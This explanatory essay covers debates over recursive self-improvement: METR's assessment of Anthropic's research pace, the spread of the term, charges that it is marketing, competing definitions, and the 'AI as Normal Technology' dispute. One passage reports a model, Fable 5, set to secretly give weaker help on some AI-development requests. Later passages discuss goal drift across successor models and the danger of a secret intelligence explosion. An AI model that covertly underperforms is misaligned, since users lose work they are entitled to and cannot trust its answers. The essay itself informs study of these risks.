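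Cotra explains that if Anthropic's progress now stays at twice the old pace, that would not show that the feedback loop is weak. Ideas get harder to find sooner when progress is faster, and Anthropic cannot hire people much faster than before, so AI would have to help more each month just to hold the new pace. A steady pace could therefore mean either that AI gave one push, which something else is now sustaining, or that a real feedback loop is just strong enough to keep up with the growing difficulty.

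Four kinds of data would help to separate these explanations:

- **The pace through 2027.** Cotra's simple extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, reaches superintelligence within a year. If it is right, progress should soon run well above twice the old rate. If progress stays there or falls back, a strong loop becomes much less likely.
- **The same measurement at other companies.** AI's help should speed up OpenAI and Google as their own agents improve. A late switch to reasoning models would produce one break in each company's curve, at a different date for each.
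- **Inputs alongside results.** Investigators would need each company's spending on staff, experiments and AI labour, together with its gains in algorithmic efficiency. METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress at Anthropic but could not publish them.
- **Teams that work with different models.** A company could give its newest model to some research teams, chosen at random, and hold it back from others for a few months. Volunteers refuse such terms, as METR found, but an employer can assign them.

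The fourth would give the clearest evidence on how much AI helps, and it would burden a company little compared with the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei has proposed for everyone. It would not show whether the help compounds, which would require tracking the pace of research over several generations of models, with tests that are not already too easy for the models.

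## Why did these terms return when they did, and are they the right words?

Commentators read METR's November 2026 assessment as news about "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that few research papers had used when the year began. The best count of it comes from Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. They searched titles and abstracts on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before publication, and by 17 October 2026 found 173 records containing the phrase or a close variant:

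| Period | New papers | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| All years before 2026 | 20 | |
| January to June 2026 | 16 | 0.1 |
| July | 13 | 0.4 |
| August | 18 | 0.6 |
| September | 51 | 1.7 |
| 1–17 October | 55 | 3.2 |

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for newspapers, company filings or web searches, or any good count for "intelligence explosion".

Part of the rise is probably relabelling. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, by Chen, Wang and Qu, surveys 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 about AI systems that take part in their own improvement. Terms like "self-refine" and "self-play" are common in this literature. So the research was already plentiful before the phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) caught on. By the autumn, researchers were using RSI in the names of systems for analysing electrocardiograms (ECG-RSI), understanding video (Video-RSI) and detecting medical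 deepfakes (MedForge-RSI).

Outside research, a few dated texts give a rough chronology. "Situational Awareness" appeared in June 2024 and AI 2027 in April 2025. Two months after that, Fortune (2025) was explaining Sam Altman's "larval" self-improvement to business readers. TechCrunch's *RSI is the new AGI* (2026) came out in May 2026, and The Batch, a newsletter about AI, used the same headline in June. Its article, *RSI Is the New AGI*, dates the moment when the phrase "erupted on social media" to Anthropic's report on AI that builds AI. Since TechCrunch had got there first, Anthropic probably enlarged a fashion that had already started. By August Der Spiegel (2026) was explaining "foom" to German readers, and in late November NPR gave the subject a segment on its main afternoon news programme, Donevan, Detrow and Yu (2026), in *What happens when AI models can improve themselves?*

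More than two thirds of the 2026 papers in the count appeared after August, so researchers seem to have followed the publicity more than they caused it.

### From forums to the press

Eliezer Yudkowsky coined "recursive self-improvement". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* credits his 2001 text, while Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites a 2007 book chapter. Cunningham compared the vocabulary of nearly thirty publications since 1965 and found that other writers never adopted most of the terms. One example is "PASTA" (Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement), which Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy proposed in 2021. "Intelligence explosion" and "recursive self-improvement" are among the few that others did adopt.

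Users of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, kept the phrase in use. *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, a forum essay by someone who joined the field in 2013 or 2014, explains that people stressed the idea because opponents at the time said that AGI was impossible, that it could not exceed humans by much, or that it would naturally be good. The idea of an AI that improves itself directly answered the second objection. Bostrom used the phrase in *Superintelligence*, which took it to readers who had never visited the forum.

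People connected with effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited resources, then began to study the intelligence explosion with economic models. Open Philanthropy, which grew alongside the movement, published Tom Davidson's takeoff model, and William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, co-wrote Forethought's paper on preparing for an explosion. Personal connections also helped the idea reach the general press. Scott Alexander, who rewrote AI 2027, had many readers in both communities, and Ross Douthat interviewed the scenario's lead author for the New York Times.

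The companies adopted the forum's terms rather late. In the spring of 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic was still writing about "no-human-involved AI R&D". By June, he and Marina Favaro had switched to "recursive self-improvement" in Anthropic's article. That same month, Clark distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which AI designs its successor by itself, from a "prosaic" one, in which AI makes the laboratories more and more productive.

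### Why 2024 to 2026?

Coding agents are the best explanation for the surge in 2026. Any programmer could now watch an agent do part of the automated research that readers previously had to imagine. According to The Batch, Claude Code solved fewer than 20% of open-ended coding problems at Anthropic in September 2025 and 76% in May 2026. A language model classified problems as open-ended if they had no clear solution or criterion for success. By September, Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's model research and development, according to Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press explainer. "Leading" meant completing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

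But agents can't explain the first wave. They were nearly useless for research when "Situational Awareness" appeared, and in METR's trial in early 2025 they still slowed experienced developers down. The authors' backgrounds probably mattered more. Whitfill and Wu's paper on compute bottlenecks calls "Situational Awareness" and AI 2027 influential essays by former OpenAI researchers, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes AI 2027 as gaining traction among AI researchers. Readers are likely to assume that someone who has left a laboratory knows things outsiders don't, even if, like Aschenbrenner, that person argues mainly from published trends.

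But being an insider was not enough by itself. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI when he published "Takeoff speeds" in 2018, and hardly anyone outside the field noticed. By 2024, ChatGPT had made many more people care what OpenAI's staff expected.

The format also helped. AI 2027 has characters, dates and two endings, and podcasts gave its authors hours to explain it. In June 2025, Kokotajlo debated Arvind Narayanan in Bankless' *AI DEBATE*. But Narayanan's own essay, a long sceptical argument without a plot, also found many more readers than he expected (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*). People evidently wanted accounts of where AI was going, whether or not they read like thrillers.

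Large investments came later. Richard Socher, an AI researcher, launched a company called Recursive Superintelligence in May 2026. He told TechCrunch that he wanted to automate all of research, from having an idea to checking whether it works. Axios reports that the company has raised hundreds of millions of dollars. Jeff Dean left his post as Google's chief scientist to start Discovery Loop, which plans to use its automated research system first on its own AI architectures. Google is supplying money and computing power, and the venture firms Khosla and Radical are leading the funding. Sakana AI in Japan opened an "RSI Lab", and OpenAI hired Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, to lead its work on recursive self-improvement.

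These ventures began about two years after "Situational Awareness", so they cannot have started the revival. (Aschenbrenner's fund is an exception, since he launched it alongside the essays.) But the ventures gave more people a reason to keep the revival going. Efrati reports in *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On ‘RSI’* that Jasjeet Sekhon, chief strategy officer at Google DeepMind, called RSI a "key part of the investment thesis" behind the industry's record spending on chips and data centres. If that spending only makes sense when AI can improve itself, anyone raising money for it needs investors to believe AI can do this.

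### Is it marketing?

A commenter on Marcus's newsletter summarized Anthropic's June case for recursive self-improvement (RSI) as "lines of code go up" and attributed it to the coming share sale. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes METR's heavily redacted report and notes alongside it that Anthropic aimed for a valuation of $1.4 trillion in November. *Hyster-AI* (Higgins, 2026) goes further and calls the fear of RSI a panic with no basis in reality.

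The Chinese version of the charge is about competition. Huxiu's *递归自我改进（RSI）成为AI新热词* ("Recursive self-improvement (RSI) becomes AI's new hot term", 2026) asks whether RSI is a gateway to superintelligence or a carefully packaged trade in fear. The charge is that the leading companies keep smaller rivals out by calling for safety audits that only they can afford. They also turn every warning into a reason to build more, by saying that stronger AI is the best defence against dangerous AI.

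The complaint about lines of code is correct, whatever anyone's motives. The figure also became less consistent as it spread, with The Batch giving the eightfold increase a third baseline, the first quarter of 2023. But a company's interest in a claim doesn't show that the claim is false, and people on the other side have interests too. Huxiu notes that Jensen Huang, who rejects the idea of choosing between safety and innovation, runs the company that sells the chips.

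RSI seems to be more than a sales pitch, because companies appear to be working on it as well as talking about it. According to a post reproduced at the head of Naam's sceptical essay, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that automating AI research is the company's top priority by a wide margin, ahead of making models that sell. That is second-hand, and a promise to automate research could itself attract investors. Still, the hiring and the new laboratories are expensive if nobody believes in them. Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, was probably about right when he saw in Anthropic's June article "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs".

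*Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement* (invertedpassion, 2026) warns that Anthropic benefits from appearing to accelerate, but argues that a crude form of recursive self-improvement already exists. Its example is the market for practice environments, in which models learn by trial and error. To teach an agent to handle a cross-border company buyout, a supplier hires an expert to build a simulated office with documents, spreadsheets and a definition of success. AI agents now help with this work, which makes the next model better at it. But human experts still supply much of what the model learns, so the term "self-improvement" somewhat overstates the models' role.

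### What counts as self-improvement?

Yudkowsky's posts described one program rewriting its own code, perhaps within days. Most people who use the phrase now picture a data centre full of AI researchers who speed up an existing trend over months or years. These researchers would work much as people do, by preparing data, adjusting settings, running experiments and training a separate successor. METR (2026) noted in July that everybody means some feedback from AI's abilities to AI's improvement, but that people disagree about how much. With Clark's terms, Ord's definition and Yudkowsky's original sense added, the main uses are these:

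| What "recursive self-improvement" means | Who uses it this way | Had it happened by late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps to improve AI at all | Karpathy, Patel, Musk, Ord | Yes, years ago |
| AI gives laboratories a compounding speed-up | Clark ("prosaic") | A speed-up at Anthropic, but no proof that it compounds |
| Feedback makes growth faster than exponential | Lambert | Not shown |
| AI designs and builds its successor by itself | Favaro and Clark ("maximalist") | No |
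| A program rewrites its own workings | Yudkowsky in 2008 | Only in experiments |

Ord's definition is the broadest, since it includes loops whose gains soon stop. The term is accurate by that standard, but readers can infer almost nothing about the future from it. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, made a similar point when he told the Associated Press that developers had for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

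*What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, a forum post, separates "easy" RSI, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI, from "hard" RSI, in which an AI restructures itself but keeps its memories and goals. Conclusions about one often don't apply to the other. A program that understood its own workings might improve them in minutes. An AI that does research but can't interpret the network it is working on has to train a new one, wait and test it. It would also face the alignment problem again with every successor, whereas a program able to edit itself might know how to preserve its goals. The easy kind therefore gives people more time, but there may also be more chances for goals to drift.

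The new sense of these terms carries both the authority and the stigma of the old one, though apparently for different audiences. Salvaggio, Huxiu and The Batch all trace it back to I. J. Good in 1965, and that origin makes a company's use of many coding agents sound like the first step of a known process. Good's argument lends little support to that impression because it started from a far more capable machine.

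The stigma shows up among programmers. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that its Fable 5 model would quietly give weaker help with some requests related to AI development, about 0.03% of traffic, and cited recursive self-improvement as part of the reason. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found the justification "pretty science-fiction". Anthropic withdrew the policy after an outcry from researchers, who had a good practical objection to a model that secretly weakens its answers. But the phrase "recursive self-improvement" made Anthropic's reasons easier to dismiss.

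Some academics also criticize the older meaning. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) describes the intelligence explosion as a sixty-year-old idea that still lacks empirical support, because "no architecture has ever demonstrated sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". That remains true of leading models, but neither Aschenbrenner nor AI 2027 had predicted that an explosion would happen by December 2025. The paper also points to steady improvement in how well models predict text, with no sign of acceleration. OpenAI's perplexity figures have since shown an acceleration, though its cause is uncertain.

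Most researchers who call their own systems recursively self-improving don't test for recursion. Chen, Zhu and Zheng read 90 studies that describe their systems this way. Twenty-six claimed that the system had become better at making improvements, which is the distinctive part of the idea. The direct test is to give the earlier and later versions of the improver the same starting system and budget, then compare what each produces. Only four of the 26 studies did this. Of all 90, only 22% ran the whole improvement loop at least twice and checked the results independently.

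Luck alone can make such a loop look productive. Chen and colleagues work through a case in which every proposed change is worthless and the scores vary at random. The system keeps a change whenever it beats the best score so far. The first proposal has a 1 in 2 chance of doing so, the second 1 in 3, the third 1 in 4, and so on. After 99 proposals, the expected number of accepted "improvements" is

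1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The final score would be higher than the first even though the system was no better. A new test would show this if its grader did not share the biases of the grader that chose the changes.

Salvaggio doubts the word "self" as well. He argues that many copies of one model in a closed loop may converge on the same ideas and amplify them into noise, like a microphone picking up its own loudspeaker. He cites an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and had the papers' human authors grade the results. The agents could do the engineering but failed at nearly everything else. They did not learn from feedback or abandon approaches that had plainly failed. This is good evidence against the maximalist kind of self-improvement with the models tested. It is much weaker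 evidence against the prosaic kind, in which a person can tell the agent to start again.

In its note, METR avoids "RSI" as a technical term and asks instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". That phrase suits the researchers' question better because it names something they could measure. Economists have made vaguer terms precise by attaching numbers to them. William Nordhaus, for example, defined an economic singularity as growth above 20% a year. "Intelligence explosion" is still a reasonable name for the hypothetical event, as long as nobody uses it for the speed-up seen so far.

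### "AI as Normal Technology"

Narayanan and his Princeton co-author, Sayash Kapoor, proposed different words in their essay "AI as Normal Technology", which came out in the same month as AI 2027. They placed AI among general-purpose technologies such as electricity, the car and the internet, all of which changed the world over decades. Thompson (2026) stresses in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that they did not mean AI was dull or unimportant.

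*AI as Normal Technology* separates progress in the laboratory from its effects. Narayanan's World Bank slides illustrate this with language models. A new model comes first, and then a company builds a product with it, such as a code editor. Early users try the product, and people and organisations change how they work only later. A better model speeds up the first stage but does little to shorten the last. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan cited Altman's admission that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users, and fewer than 7% of paying ones, were using its reasoning models on a given day.

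That example shows that people can ignore a capability they already have. It is weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement, because an AI company can adopt its own model on the day it finishes training. Slow adoption by hospitals and law firms would not slow research at Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor answer this with a separate argument that building very capable AI also requires contact with the world outside the laboratory, and that a better technical design cannot remove this need. They concede that their whole thesis might be wrong and that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved".

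When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, interest in their essay surged. They called this strange on their site, AI as Normal Technology, because one product is little evidence about a trend they expect to last for decades. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said the framework was correct and useful unless some discontinuity occurred, for example through recursive self-improvement. He thought people should take that possibility seriously, though he titled this part of the talk "Why I'm not losing sleep over recursive self-improvement".

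The AI Futures Project's reply to the original essay, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, expects a self-improvement loop within two to ten years, ending in models so capable that Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what AI cannot do would no longer matter. The reply shows clearly where the two sides disagree but doesn't settle the matter, since it relies on timelines and takeoff forecasts that the sceptics reject. Another response, oliviahelens's *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular because people would like it to be true. Like the charge that these terms are marketing, this concerns people's motives and is equally weak evidence about who is right.

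An essay written jointly by both camps was more useful. It began at the CSET workshop of July 2025, where some participants spent two days looking for firm disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini wrote a first draft, and Asterisk magazine published the essay that November. Narayanan, Kapoor and three people who co-wrote AI 2027 agreed that AI is a normal technology until it can do virtually everything people do, at least as well as the best of them. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal at all if it arrived within ten years. Before then, they expected automating part of AI research to speed up progress, but not dramatically, because some other part would become the bottleneck.

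Some of their shared predictions look odd together, which is perhaps why both camps could sign them. They thought AI might beat experts on every standard test by 2027 or 2028 but might still be unable to book a flight to Paris reliably in 2029. They also expected AI to be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That already looks wrong, at least in mathematics, because OpenAI's Astra solved long-standing problems in 2026.

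Kapoor and colleagues also agreed that a secret intelligence explosion "or anything remotely similar" would be dangerous, and that governments should look out for one. The sceptics could sign this because rapid progress hidden inside a company would be a problem even well short of superintelligence. Both camps wanted the public to learn quickly about new capabilities, safety incidents and the rules companies give their models, and planned to develop measures that would show which of them was right. They have since moved further apart. In the joint essay, three members of the AI 2027 group gave median forecasts of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for AI that matches the best people at virtually everything. A year later, after METR's assessment, the group expected AI able to replace the best human researchers in 2027, while Narayanan had told his audience in Seoul that he was still sleeping well.
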